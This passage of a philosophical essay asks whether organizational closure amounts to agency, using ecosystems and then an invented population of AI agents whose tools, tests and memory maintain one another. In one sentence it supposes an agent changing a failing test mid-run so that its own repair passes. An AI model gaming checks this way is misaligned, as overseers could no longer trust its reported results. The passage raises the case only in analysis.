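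However, they add that any process in the network would tend to run down if isolated from the rest. Two species that merely help each other would fail this test. *Bromelia balansae* survived a year without its spiders, so the plant doesn't need them in the required sense. A meadow in which clover and bumblebees would each die out without the other might pass. Since some ecosystems may count as individuals on this definition, the case against their agency must rest mainly on the other two conditions.

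### Forests that make rain and shrubs that burn

Many forests recycle rain. Trees draw water from the soil and release it as vapour through their leaves, and some of it falls on the forest again. Suppose a forest receives 600 millimetres of rain a year from the sea, and a quarter of its total rainfall comes from its own vapour. The total is then 600 ÷ 0.75, or 800 millimetres. If the supply from the sea halves in a dry year and the recycled share is still a quarter, the total also halves, to 400 millimetres. The forest affects its climate in both years, but the recycled share stays the same. To modulate that effect, the forest would have to change the share in response to its own shortage of water. Raising it to 40 percent, for instance, would increase the dry year's total to 500 millimetres.

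Trees do respond to drought, but often in the opposite direction, by closing the pores in their leaves. This saves water for the tree but leaves less vapour to return as rain. If the recycled share fell to 20 percent, the total would be only 375 millimetres. Each tree modulates its own exchange with the air, and together these responses can make the forest's shortage worse. Some forests may do better, for example if deep roots let the trees keep releasing vapour through a dry season. Even then, the response would belong to the forest only if it depended on the condition of the forest as a whole, not just on each tree's own water supply.

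Shrubs that promote fire are a harder case. Dead wood builds up between fires, so the longer a stand of shrubs goes without burning, the more readily it burns, and the fire clears the ground for the shrubs to regrow. The stand's condition therefore changes its exposure to fire in a way that helps to maintain the stand. This might be modulation, or dead wood might just be one more variable in the first equation. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that such choices are often up to whoever builds the model, and say that a more principled test would be desirable. Their formal definition is also easy to meet, because a change counts as adaptive if it helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system, which the shrubs do on a generous reading.

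### Regulation

*Biological regulation* (Bich, Mossio and colleagues, 2015) provides a stricter test by distinguishing regulation from stability. A system can be stable because its parts absorb a disturbance through their ordinary interactions. Regulation requires a dedicated subsystem that responds to the disturbance by changing how the other parts work. Bich and colleagues call this second-order control because it acts on the constraints that produce and maintain the organism. The subsystem must also be "dynamically decoupled", meaning that its activity doesn't simply follow from the processes it controls.

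For example, a bacterium that feeds on lactose would waste energy if it always made lactase, the enzyme that splits the sugar. When there is no lactose, a protein called a repressor binds to the bacterium's DNA and blocks the gene for lactase. When lactose arrives, the cell converts a little of it into a molecule that binds to the repressor and detaches it from the DNA, so the cell starts making the enzyme. The repressor changes what the rest of the cell does when conditions change, without digesting anything itself.

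Bich describes a more elaborate case, the cyanobacterium *Synechococcus*, which gets energy from photosynthesis and also fixes nitrogen. The oxygen from photosynthesis is toxic to the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. An internal clock tracks the cycle of light and darkness and activates different genes by day and by night, so the cell photosynthesizes during the day and fixes nitrogen at night.

The shrubs and fires form a feedback loop, but the shrubs have nothing like the repressor or the clock to regulate it. The dead wood that fuels the fires is a by-product of the shrubs' growth, so the timing of fires follows from the same growth and burning that a regulator would have to control.

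A population can even coordinate its members without having a regulator of its own. Many bacteria release a signalling molecule and respond to its local concentration, a process called quorum sensing. When there are enough bacteria nearby, they may all begin to form a film or move together. Bich describes this as a way for individual bacteria to regulate their own activities according to the number and state of their neighbours. Each cell has its own copy of the genes that switch on and its own machinery for responding to the signal.

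Advocates of ecological closure say that ecosystems typically lack the agency and regulation that characterize organisms. They are responding to the charge that attributing functions to an ecosystem's parts means treating it as a superorganism, and they reply that functions require only closure. The word "typically" allows exceptions, but anyone who proposes one would have to identify what regulates the ecosystem.

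The two tests are in some tension. Barandiaran and colleagues say that modulation must come from the system as a whole, not from a subsystem in charge, whereas Bich and colleagues require a dedicated subsystem. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Barandiaran and colleagues are worried about a controller that follows a fixed norm regardless of the agent's condition. The lactose repressor, by contrast, responds to what is happening in the cell, and the cell makes and replaces it. Bechtel and Bich raise the underlying question of what organism we attribute such actions to, and answer that it is the whole organized system. The shrubs have no dedicated regulator, and it's hard to see their build-up of dead wood as something the whole stand does.

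### Healthy and unhealthy ecosystems

On the organizational account, the parts of a closed ecosystem do have norms. If a meadow persists only because bees pollinate its clover, pollination is what the bees are supposed to do there, and bees that stop pollinating are malfunctioning. On this basis, advocates of the account call an ecosystem healthy if no malfunction threatens its self-maintenance, or if something compensates for malfunctions that would otherwise threaten it. They compare the second case to a person with a faulty heart valve whose heart muscle adapts so well that the person never has symptoms.

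So a species can be healthy for one ecosystem and harmful to another. The bumblebee *Bombus terrestris* is not native to New Zealand, but it pollinates kiwifruit and at least 53 species of native plants there, apparently without harming the ecosystems it joined. Elsewhere it takes nest sites from local bees and spreads parasites, and several studies have linked it to lower seed production in native plants. Being native is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for contributing to an ecosystem's health.

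The advocates' clearest case of an unhealthy ecosystem is the Caribbean island of Redonda, where introduced goats and rats destroyed nearly all the trees and almost wiped out several native lizards. The advocates argue that this was not a new healthy ecosystem, because too few species remained to keep it going. A critic could reply that, by the advocates' own account, the animals arrived in the late 1500s, so something on the island sustained them for about four centuries. Anyone who calls the island sick has to say whether the old organization or the one that replaced it was failing to maintain itself.

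Even if the diagnosis is right, the island did not act on it. People started a restoration programme in 2017, and the vegetation soon began to grow back. Redonda was like the surgical patient, whose body determines the standard that somebody else has to meet. A norm for the parts is a condition they must meet for the system to continue. To be an agent, the system would also have to change what it does when they fail to meet that condition.

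The advocates give examples of ecosystems adjusting in this way. When pollen is scarce, for instance, some bumblebees bite the leaves of plants, which makes the plants flower sooner. The bees get food, pollination continues, and the ecosystem benefits. But the bee responds to its own shortage of pollen, and would presumably do the same in an ecosystem that gained nothing from it. The advocates themselves say that the capacity to adjust to changing conditions belongs to the organisms in an ecosystem. So the example fits their statement that ecosystems typically lack regulation better than the idea that ecosystems regulate themselves.

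### Agency as an addition to closure

Moreno doesn't think closure amounts to agency either. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, notes that for Moreno and Mossio closure is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. They add a layer of regulation, in which second-order constraints adjust the closed organization "so as to handle deleterious variations". In their account, agency consists of a class of functions that involve the system's interactions with its surroundings. Their goal is to maintain the whole system, and their norms are the conditions under which it can exist.

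Barandiaran and colleagues report an earlier version of this idea from Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, for whom the simplest agents are chemical systems that actively control the conditions at their boundary to maintain themselves. Their example is a cell that pumps ions through its membrane against their natural direction of flow. The cell does this work, and adjusts it, to keep its internal concentrations within the range it needs.

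On Moreno's account, agency also requires regulation, which a cell has and a forest lacks. Without that requirement, a forest that recycles rain would be an agent, because it influences its surroundings in ways that help to maintain it. Closure explains why there is a system for an action to benefit and why some outcomes count as failures, but it doesn't explain the action itself.

### Acting ahead of time

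López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, separate four properties that other writers often run together:

- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates its own constraints while matter and energy pass through it.
- **Goal-directedness:** the system tends to maintain or restore the conditions it needs to continue.
- **Agency:** the system modulates its interactions with its surroundings from within, in anticipation of what may happen.
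- **Open-endedness:** the system can rebuild the norms, and the means of sensing and acting, that determine what it will need in future.

They derive these by removing particular relations from a diagram of how a self-producing cell works and seeing which properties remain. They don't present them as successive stages of evolution. Some combinations contain others, while some just differ.

An ecosystem such as a closed forest regenerates some of its own constraints, so it might be autonomous in this sense. If it tends to recover after a storm, it might also be goal-directed. Neither would make it an agent, because it can recover from damage without anticipating it. Many trees anticipate winter, using the shortening days as a cue to shed their leaves, but each tree does this for itself, and the forest as a whole need not have any way of anticipating winter.

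López-Díaz and Gershenson criticize both accounts above. They say that Moreno and Mossio treat agency as a basic property that comes with life, and that Barandiaran and colleagues tie it too closely to stable, goal-directed behaviour, which flames, hurricanes and thermostats can also show. The first criticism seems overstated, since Moreno and Mossio specify what has to be added to closure. The second is only partly fair, because Barandiaran and colleagues require a self-maintaining network, which a thermostat doesn't have. However, their condition for adaptive change is loose enough that the burning shrubs meet it. Requiring anticipation would make it harder for the shrubs to qualify as agents.

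López-Díaz and Gershenson also argue that closure produces a primitive form of anticipation when it unfolds over time. This seems to threaten the distinction between closure and agency, because if it were true of every closed system, a closed meadow would already have the beginnings of agency. But they mean semantic closure, in which a system contains symbols that help to build the machinery that interprets them. A cell's genes, for example, carry the instructions for the ribosomes that help to translate them. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat semantic closure as the same property as organizational closure, which may be reasonable for cells. A meadow, however, has no shared set of instructions that its members read to build it. If meadows can be closed, then a system can have organizational closure without semantic closure, and the argument from closure to anticipation doesn't apply to meadows.

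### Why closure is not enough

The case against treating every closed system as an agent can be stated in four steps:

1. An agent is an individual that modulates its interactions with its surroundings according to norms of its own.
2. Closure requires only that a system's constraints maintain one another.
3. Some possible systems meet the condition in step 2 without modulating their interactions in this way.
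4. Therefore, closure is not sufficient for agency.

Premise 1 is open to dispute, but the conclusion holds under most of the alternatives. If agency requires mental states, then agency is even further from closure. Barandiaran and colleagues also quote a much looser definition from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, in which an agent is anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. That definition probably includes thermostats, but it still excludes a closed system with no sensors. Defining an agent as anything that maintains itself would avoid the conclusion, but the word would then no longer distinguish swimming towards food from passive osmosis.

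Premise 2 follows from the definition of closure. It would be false of semantic closure, which requires more. People who say that closure is enough for agency may mean semantic closure.

Premise 3 needs only one possible example, so the argument doesn't depend on whether any real ecosystem is closed. Two molecules that speed up each other's production are such an example. If the first runs low, less of the second forms, which slows the production of the first even more. The pair responds to its own condition, but in a way that makes the shortage worse, and the definition of closure doesn't rule this out.

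Because agency requires regulation as well as closure, even strong evidence of closure is not evidence of agency. Some ecosystems might still be agents, since a particular ecosystem might have both.

### Where the norms come from

Corti questions whether closure provides norms that don't depend on an observer. Defenders of the organizational account usually argue that a heart ought to pump blood because otherwise the animal would cease to exist. Corti compares this with an argument about rain. If the sun didn't warm a body of water, there would be no rain, but it doesn't follow that the sun ought to warm the water, or that doing so is its function.

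Corti argues that if one causal condition doesn't create an "ought", two conditions that depend on each other don't create one either. The body maintains the heart, whereas rain doesn't maintain the sun, but for Corti this difference only adds another causal dependence. Replacing "exist" with "persist", or talking about the whole organism instead of its parts, doesn't help. If we feel that an animal's death matters in a way that the end of a shower doesn't, we are relying on the value of life, which closure doesn't supply. Corti thinks Garson's example of panic disorder is troubling for the same reason. It seems wrong to say that the parts of a self-sustaining panic ought to keep it going.

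This is a strong objection to one way of defending the account. The organizational theorist can still say that the heart must pump if the animal is to live, but it is just as true that the sun must warm the water if rain is to fall. Corti suggests that theorists might instead stipulate that certain contributions to a closed organization count as norms, and defend the stipulation by showing that it helps explain things. That would probably be enough for an ecologist who wants to say that a lake is malfunctioning, but the claim that the lake sets its own standards would be harder to defend.

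If Corti is right, closure is even further from agency, because it lacks the norms as well as the modulation. But the objection also affects bacteria, whose norms are supposed to come from the same source. Regulation may offer a partial answer. When a cell detects a harmful change and counteracts it, the cell's own activity separates the states it corrects from those it leaves alone. A thermostat also corrects the temperature, but somebody else built it and chose the setting, whereas a cell's correcting mechanism depends on the cell it helps to keep alive. Regulation of this kind gives us something to look for besides our own view of what would be good for the cell, though it doesn't prove that the cell ought to survive. Most ecosystems don't seem to regulate themselves in this way.

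### A little agency

Another objection is that agency comes in degrees. López-Díaz and Gershenson want to replace the all-or-nothing question with a profile of measurable features, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that normativity can be stronger or weaker. Perhaps, then, a bacterium has some agency and a closed ecosystem has a little less.

Agency may well come in degrees, but a system with more closure doesn't necessarily have more agency. If a pond gained several new species that depend on one another, its closed set would contain more constraints, but the pond might be no better at responding to a drought. To show that an ecosystem has a little agency, one would need to find a little regulation or anticipation in it. The pair of molecules has closure but neither regulation nor anticipation, so closure isn't sufficient for even a small amount of agency.

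A beaver pond is probably the best candidate. When the dam leaks, the beavers repair it and the water level rises again. The beavers are part of the system, they respond to a change in it, and their response helps maintain the pond they depend on. This is much closer to regulation than the build-up of dead wood in a stand of shrubs. Someone who thinks agency comes in degrees could reasonably attribute a small degree of it to the pond.

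But the beavers keep the water at a level that suits beavers, even if this drowns nearby trees. If they died out, the other species could not replace their response. It therefore seems more accurate to say the pond contains agents whose actions help maintain it. The difference would matter less if the beavers also responded to the needs of the other species, or if those species could influence how the beavers managed the dam. The pond would then have something closer to norms of its own.

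### Groups that do not maintain themselves

All these accounts of minimal agency start with self-maintenance, but some theories of group agency don't require it. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count a system as an agent if it has states that represent how things are and states that specify how things should be, and can act on both. One of their examples is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright on a table. The robot doesn't have to repair itself or help produce its own parts.

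A group can meet these conditions if its members organize themselves in the right way. Suppose a board's three directors vote on whether a pipe is unsafe, whether an unsafe pipe must be closed, and whether to close this one. The first votes yes on all three. The second agrees that the pipe is unsafe but denies that unsafe pipes must be closed, and the third thinks unsafe pipes must be closed but denies that this one is unsafe, so both vote against closing it. By majority vote, the board holds that the pipe is unsafe and that unsafe pipes must be closed, but decides not to close it. The board needs a procedure that keeps its judgements consistent, such as letting the first two votes settle the third.

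Barandiaran and colleagues might object that such a board isn't a genuine agent if its goals come entirely from outside. But if List and Pettit are right, closure isn't necessary for agency either. A company could be an agent even if outsiders supplied everything that kept it running. A meadow that maintained itself wouldn't be an agent unless something in it represented the meadow's state and guided its behavior.

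## What would a closed population of AI agents look like?

A group of AI agents might maintain itself without being an agent, as a meadow might. It could also be an agent that outsiders keep going, as a company might be. To find out whether the group is closed, we have to list its constraints and work out which ones keep which others working. Real systems have too many parts for a first attempt, so it helps to start with an invented one.

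### Six items

In this hypothetical example, a company runs a few dozen AI agents that clean up data for its customers. The agents share a tool library, a test suite and a memory. The library holds small programs and written procedures, such as one for downloading exchange rates from a bank's website. The test suite automatically runs each tool on sample data and compares the result with the right answer. The memory holds the agents' notes on what customers want, what each tool is for and what has gone wrong before.

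The tools, tests and memory all deteriorate without upkeep. Tools fail when the websites and programs they rely on change. An agent can write a repair, but without the tests it can't tell which tools have failed or whether the repair works. Tests become outdated when the right answers change, such as when customers start wanting prices in euros, and agents need the notes in the memory to rewrite the tests. The memory fills up with duplicates and notes that are no longer true, and agents need tools to find and remove them.

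The company also has a report generator, which uses the tools to write a weekly summary for managers. Nothing else in the population needs the summary. An AI developer supplies the model weights, the numbers that determine how the agents' underlying model responds. The company supplies a cloud account, through which it rents computers.

| Item | Enables | Depends on | Subject to closure? |
|---|---|---|---|
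| Tool library | Shared memory, report generator | Test suite, weights, account | Yes |
| Test suite | Tool library | Shared memory, weights, account | Yes |
| Shared memory | Test suite | Tool library, weights, account | Yes |
| Report generator | Nothing | Tool library, weights, account | No |
| Model weights | The four items above | Nothing in the table | No |
| Cloud account | The first four items | Nothing in the table | No |

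Three of the six items are both enabling and dependent. The tests keep the tools working, the tools keep the memory in order, and the memory keeps the tests up to date. The report generator may be useful to the managers, but it has no organizational function because, like an enzyme that has leaked out of a cell, it does nothing to maintain the system that maintains it. The weights and the account are boundary conditions. The system needs them but does not maintain them, just as a forest needs sunlight but does not produce it.

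The agents themselves have no row in the table. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes a single agent as a stateless model with memory and tools added. A stateless model retains nothing from one task to the next. When one of the company's agents finishes a task, only the weights, the tools and whatever it wrote in the memory remain, and these are already in the table. While it is working, the agent is better described as a process that these items shape. An agent with lasting instructions of its own would need a separate row.

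(Wibowo and Polyzos also call some groups of agents "closed", but they mean that the agents work under a single system of control. A group could be closed in that sense even if people did all its maintenance.)

### How software wears out

Closure requires constraints that wear out, and computer files hardly do. Montévil and Mossio similarly contrast computers with organisms because a computer's components don't disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart. The company could copy its tool library to a disk and find every character intact ten years later.

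By then, however, many of the tools would no longer work. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of decay in skills, which are reusable procedures for AI agents. A skill can be correct when written and fail later because a web address, software package or login method has changed. Whether a change matters depends on how the skill uses the outdated item. An old version number in a comment is harmless, but the same number in an install command can make the skill fail. This fits the definition of dependence well, since one constraint needs another only for the features that let it do its job. In a tool, the feature that degrades is its compatibility with the software around it.

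This decay can be hard to notice. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that a skill may become stale without any signal and go on providing obsolete guidance. A broken enzyme usually stops working, but a stale tool may keep producing wrong answers that look right. The loop therefore depends more on its tests than it would if every broken tool crashed.

Another difference is that enzymes fall apart through their own chemistry, whereas the company's tools fail because other people update their software. If the company froze every program and data source its tools rely on, and its customers never changed their minds, the tools might work indefinitely without tests. The three items would then no longer need one another, so the closure would disappear even though the items themselves hadn't changed. An active cell can't escape the need for repair this way.

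Some engineers use "closure" more loosely. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines "maintenance closure" as keeping a system's score at or above a given share of its baseline (say, 90 percent) for a given number of days, while the surrounding software changes and nobody patches the system. This is a useful test of reliability, but a single sturdy program could pass it even if none of its parts maintain one another. The company's agents could also fail it despite being closed, if their repairs were too slow.

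Automatic maintenance isn't sufficient for closure either. *SkillOps* (2026) treats skill libraries as "self-maintaining software ecosystems". Its rules detect signs of decay, such as duplicate skills, records of failure and missing validators (checks on a skill's results). These rules are also constraints and can become outdated. If only a human programmer can update them, they are a boundary condition for the library. They would belong to a closed set only if something in the population that depends on them also kept them up to date.

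### What flows, and what stays the same

In the simple model of an ecosystem, plants, animals and decomposers constrain a flow of carbon. In the company's population, tasks, data, money and computation flow. Tasks arrive from customers and leave as finished work. The tools shape what happens to the data, the notes in the memory steer the agents towards methods that have worked before, and the account determines how much computation they can use. Money comes in from the company and goes out to the cloud provider.

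Garnier (2026), in *Agentic Hives*, builds a mathematical model with similar flows, in which AI agents duplicate, specialise and die. The agents belong to families, such as planners and coders, that compete for computing power and memory. The size N of a family changes at the rate

dN/dt = V × N

where V is the value of one more agent in that family minus the cost of keeping it. A family grows while V is positive and shrinks while it is negative. The families can also raise or lower one another's output. However, the total cost of all the agents can't exceed a budget, and the model takes the budget as given. The money is therefore a boundary condition, just as it is for the company's agents so far.

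A test suite that agents keep rewriting can still be a constraint, because a constraint has to stay the same only while it acts. Suppose a test run takes ten minutes and sorts a batch of proposed repairs into those that work and those that don't. The suite affects the outcome and is the same at the end of the run as at the start, so it is a constraint on that time scale. It may create temporary files and then delete them, much as an enzyme binds a molecule and then releases it. Over several weeks, agents add new tests and replace old ones, so on that time scale the suite is the product and the notes that guide the rewriting are the constraint.

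If an agent changed a failing test mid-run to make its own repair pass, the test suite would stop being a constraint, because the run would have altered what was supposed to determine its outcome. So the loop holds only if agents rarely do this or aren't permitted to.

The memory is less clearly a constraint, because agents add notes to it while they work. Only the notes that stay the same until a task is finished constrain that task. A tool might tidy those notes in a minute, and they might then guide the rewriting of tests for weeks. The loop therefore contains both fast and slow processes, as any closed loop must. Money isn't a constraint, because spending uses it up, but the account that holds it could count as one, because it stays much the same from one payment to the next.

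### When the tools pay for the account

Now suppose the company stops paying the bill and customers pay for their cleaned data directly into the cloud account, with no change to the software. The account then depends on the tools that clean the data, and the tools still depend on the account. Four of the six items are now closed: the tools, the tests, the memory and the account. The ratio that El-Hani and colleagues suggest, of constraints inside the closed set to those outside it, has risen from 1 (3/3) to 2 (4/2).

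If customers paid for the weekly reports instead, the report generator would bring in the money, and five of the six items would be closed. The generator would gain an organizational function because of what people chose to buy, even though it worked as before.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an AI agent would need to pay its own way. Its expected revenue must at least equal its operating cost:

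E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Inference means running the model, and retries are the cost of failed attempts. If the company's agents spent $30, $5, $10, $1 and $4 a day on these, they would need to bring in $50 a day to break even. With revenue of $55, the account would grow by $5 a day. If outdated tests then let faulty tools through and the cost of retries rose from $4 to $12, the account would shrink by $3 a day. The tests therefore help to maintain the account even though no customer pays for them.

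But money doesn't give the population full control of its account. Qu and colleagues note that an agent with plenty of funds may still depend on one hosting provider, and that shutting down its account stops the agent whatever its balance. The account needs a positive balance, which the tools maintain, and the provider's permission, which remains a boundary condition. The account therefore still depends on the tools, but the count of four suggests more control than the population has.

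The account's dependence on the tools may also be too indirect. After a tool has cleaned the data, a customer must accept the work, a bank must transfer the money and the provider must credit the account. Montévil and Mossio's hunters and cooks presumably fall short of strict closure because of intermediate steps like these. Under strict closure, only the tools, tests and memory form a closed set. The account also belongs to the set if "directly" is read more loosely, as it must be for most ecosystems to count as closed. Anyone who applies the looser reading to a forest should therefore apply it here too.

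### A population that resembles a farm

A farm is a better comparison for a population of AI agents than a wild ecosystem is, because no company decides what a wild ecosystem should produce. Nunes-Neto and colleagues have extended the organizational account to farms. They call a farm a social-ecological system because it combines living things with human practices and institutions. Their example is an apple-growing area next to a national park in Chapada Diamantina, in the Brazilian state of Bahia.

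The three constraints in the ecological part are apple trees, wild bees and soil organisms. The trees provide flowers for the bees, which pollinate them so that fruit forms. The soil organisms break down the fruit and release the nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium that the trees need. Each constraint is therefore both enabling and dependent. The link from bees to soil organisms is rather weak, because leaves and twigs would feed the soil organisms even if no fruit formed, and growers take much of the fruit away.

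Nunes-Neto and colleagues then add people, which gives a hierarchy of four levels. Each level acts on the one below, and the company's agents fit into a similar scheme:

| Level | Apple farm | Company's AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| L1: what flows | Carbon in the fruit | Tasks, data, money, computation |
| L2: constraints on the flow | Trees, bees, soil organisms | Tools, tests, memory |
| L3: rules for the items at L2 | Farming practices, expected yields | Which repairs need approval, how accurate the tools must be |
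| L4: rules for the people at L3 | Farm laws, bank lending, shared values | AI laws, company policy, providers' terms |

The constraints at L2 have basic functions, such as pollination. The rules at L3 and L4 have regulatory functions, because they adjust how the lower levels work. A grower's assumption that bees should pollinate a certain share of the flowers is a rule at L3. A public bank's policy of lending for one kind of farming but not another belongs to L4, because it affects what growers do.

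Nunes-Neto and colleagues define the upper levels by norms instead of groups of people, because one person can have several roles. A farmer who plants trees may also campaign to change the farm laws. This is helpful for AI agents because it leaves open who does the work at each level. An engineer might both approve repairs and rewrite the approval policy. The company could also let one AI agent decide which repairs the others should do first, which would be work at L3. In Garnier's model, a program called the orchestrator has a similar role. It divides computing power according to preferences that come with the model, so in practice somebody would have to choose them.

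The population also resembles the farm in its purpose. According to López-Díaz and Gershenson, a user or designer gives an artifact such as a hammer or a thermostat its function, whereas the functions of an organism's parts come from within the organism. An apple tree on a farm has both kinds of function, since it bears fruit for the grower and flowers for the bees. The company's tools also have both, because they clean data for customers and keep the memory in order.

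Farm animals and plants often depend on people. Domesticated apple trees, for example, need growers to reproduce, and Nunes-Neto and colleagues call such organisms "biocultural objects". A loop of trees, bees and soil organisms might last for the lifetime of the trees, but somebody has to plant the next orchard. Similarly, the loop of tools, tests and memory might run for months on the same weights, but when the developer withdraws the model, the company has to choose another.

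In both cases, the upper levels can damage the lower ones. Nunes-Neto and colleagues argue that growers can raise a tree's yield, but that the tree will bear no fruit if they undermine the mutual dependence of its roots, trunk and leaves. They do not settle how far people can adjust such a system without destroying it. The company would face the same problem if it told its agents to spend less time on tests and more on customers. Output would rise for a few weeks and then fall as the tools stopped working.

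People may even belong to the closed system. If the growers live on what they earn from apples, they and the trees depend on each other. The largest closed set would then include the growers, at least on the looser reading of "directly". The same would be true of a company that depended on its agents' earnings and did part of their maintenance. It probably wouldn't be true of the developer who supplies the weights. The developer may need its customers as a group, but the fees from one small population make no noticeable difference to it, just as one cell in a blood vessel makes none to the flow of blood.

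So a population of AI agents resembles a farm more than a wild ecosystem, though a farm still has wild parts. If the growers left Chapada Diamantina, the bees and soil organisms would survive in some form. The company's tools, tests and memory have no wild counterparts, and people wrote the first version of each, so a greenhouse with potting soil and purchased bees might be a better comparison.

### Where the comparison with ecosystems breaks down

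Organisms maintain themselves, but AI agents mostly don't. A bee digests its own food and repairs its own tissues, whether or not the meadow it lives in is closed. Each of the company's agents runs on weights it didn't make, and it pays for its computing time only if the tools earn money. The agents can still form a closed set, because the members of such a set don't have to maintain themselves individually. Ribosomes and enzymes can't maintain themselves either, and the cell they belong to is the standard example of closure.

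The company's population of agents is closed only as a whole, if at all, whereas a closed meadow contains many organisms that are themselves closed. In this respect the population is more like a cell than a meadow. A fox can leave a wood and live elsewhere, but an agent that lost the tools and the memory would have only the weights and its current instructions to work with. However, the company could switch everything off for a month and restart it with fairly minor repairs, while a month's shutdown would kill most cells.

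Copying and switching roles are also much easier for AI agents. A bee can't become a decomposer, but the company can turn a data-cleaning agent into a tester by changing its instructions. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) describes how developers can configure one model into agents with different functions, and how the connections between these agents can keep changing. No particular agent is then essential, as long as some agent fills each role. El-Hani and colleagues allow that a system can persist even when all its parts are replaced, if the same roles continue, so thousands of agents could come and go without breaking the loop. This is another change of scale, from individuals to roles and the records that support them.

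Copying agents doesn't make a population more closed. If the company went from 30 agents to 3,000, the same three items would still depend on one another. The number of agents can also be hard to define. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) counts a new member only when another active system joins and can help add more, so copying the weights to a new computer isn't enough. A population could grow quickly by this measure even if people maintained every tool it used, and a closed population could stay the same size for years.

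Copies can weaken a dependence for a while, though. If the company keeps a backup of its test suite, the agents can restore a lost test without consulting the memory. But the backup goes out of date, so in the long run they still need the notes in the memory to write new tests.

It matters more that many agents share one underlying model. Bees and clover rarely die of the same disease, but *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a lineage of AI systems, such as the many running copies of one company's model, can be hit all at once by a failure of its weights or infrastructure, a hardware shortage or a coordinated shutdown. A shared model doesn't prevent closure, because closure doesn't require the parts to fail independently, but it can weaken the links in the loop.

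For example, suppose one repair in ten contains an error and the tests miss one error in ten. If these mistakes are independent, one repair in a hundred enters the library with an error. But suppose the same model writes both the repairs and the tests, and its tests miss every error in its repairs. Then one repair in ten enters the library with an error, the same as with no tests. A real population would probably fall between these two cases. Using different models for the repairs and the tests might help if the models make different mistakes.

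Finally, people supply the resources an AI agent population depends on and can withdraw them. This alone doesn't rule out closure, since every closed system relies on conditions it doesn't control. But a forest's behavior has no effect on the sun, whereas a provider may close an account because of what the agents did. The population's closure is therefore fragile, because its continued existence depends on other people's decisions.

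If an engineer also did the maintenance, finding and fixing every broken tool, the tools would depend on the engineer instead of the tests, and the loop would be gone. The agents' own items would then not form a closed set, though a larger set that included the engineer might. Real projects can involve a lot of human maintenance. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robotics project in which people made 113 repairs to the tests, memory and other parts that supported a skill library, about twice the number of accepted changes to the skills themselves.

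### A closed system without agents

The bees in a closed meadow are agents in the philosophical sense, even if the meadow isn't. In the company's population, it might be that neither the individual AI agents nor the population as a whole are agents in that sense. Each AI agent takes its goals from its instructions and doesn't maintain itself, so it fails the conditions for agency that theorists of closure usually set. It might still count as an agent on List and Pettit's account, which doesn't require self-maintenance.

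The population as a whole is a harder case, because the test suite is more like a regulator than anything in a meadow is. It detects a failure and leads the agents to repair the tool responsible. But it tests for what customers want, and a tool can fail a test without threatening the population. When income from the tools pays for the account, satisfying customers matters more to the population's survival, since disappointing them eventually stops the computers. Even then, nothing in the example responds to a falling balance.

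The company could add a part that did. When money ran low, for instance, this part might turn down unprofitable customers and move agents from cleaning data to repairing tools. If the rest of the population also maintained that part, the whole could reasonably be called an agent, although people would still have written its first rules. Without such a part, the tools, tests and memory could maintain one another for years, each with a function it could fail to perform, and there might still be no agent anywhere in the system.

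## Do existing populations of AI agents maintain themselves in this way?

We could stipulate which items depended on which in the invented data-cleaning company, but researchers studying a real population have to find out what the parts are, what keeps each one working and who does the upkeep. Several populations of AI agents have now run long enough, and left good enough records, for researchers to make a first attempt at this.

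### How to test for closure

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a procedure with six steps:

1. Specify the phenomenon to explain, the scale, the period, the boundary of the system and the signs that it is still working.
2. Separate the constraints from the faster processes they shape, and estimate how quickly each constraint acts, decays and gets replaced.
3. Draw a graph with an arrow from each constraint to whatever it produces, repairs or adjusts. List everything that comes from outside.
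4. Disable one constraint at a time and see whether the phenomenon changes as the graph predicts.
5. See whether the system restores the missing constraint or finds a way around it, or whether a host or an experimenter supplies a new one.
6. Repeat the analysis with other boundaries, time scales and ways of dividing the system into parts.

Step 4 needs controls because an intervention can change several things at once. If researchers tested a shared memory by switching off a server that also held the tools, they couldn't tell which loss caused the damage.

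The result is a profile of scores rather than a yes or no, with each constraint scored from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence shows that it matters, that the system regenerates it, and that nothing outside keeps supplying it. López-Díaz and Gershenson advise against combining the scores. Suppose the invented company scored 0.9 for its tools, 0.8 for its tests and 0.2 for its memory. The average of 0.63 would obscure the poor evidence for memory, which undermines the case for the whole loop because the loop runs through all three items. The procedure doesn't say how to turn experimental results into scores, so two teams might score the same population differently.

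### What removing a starfish shows

Ecologists have long used removal experiments like those in step 4. When Robert Paine removed starfish from rock pools, mussels crowded out other species. This is good evidence for an arrow in the graph from the starfish to the diversity of the pools, but not for an arrow back. To learn what the starfish need, someone would have to remove other species and watch the starfish. There may well be no arrow back, since the starfish eat mussels, which became more plentiful without them.

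Recovery can also be misleading, because the replacement may come from outside the system. If starfish reappeared in a pool a few years later, they might have drifted in as larvae from another shore. This is why step 5 is to check where the replacement came from.

A removal that has no visible effect is even harder to interpret. A pool might have a second predator that also eats mussels but usually finds few because the starfish get there first. If an experimenter removed only the starfish, the second predator would eat more mussels and the pool might hardly change. Removing only the second predator would also have little effect. The experimenter might conclude that neither predator matters. They would have to remove both to learn that the pool needs at least one. With ten possible stand-ins, there are 1,024 combinations to test. This is a serious problem for studying AI agents, because almost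 any copy of a model can stand in for another.

Total removal can also be too harsh a test. A cell that lost all its ribosomes couldn't make new ones, even though its constraints are closed. Destroying some ribosomes and seeing whether the cell replaces them would be more informative. Similarly, researchers studying AI agents should delete some tests or tools before deleting all of them.

### A busy network that people keep running

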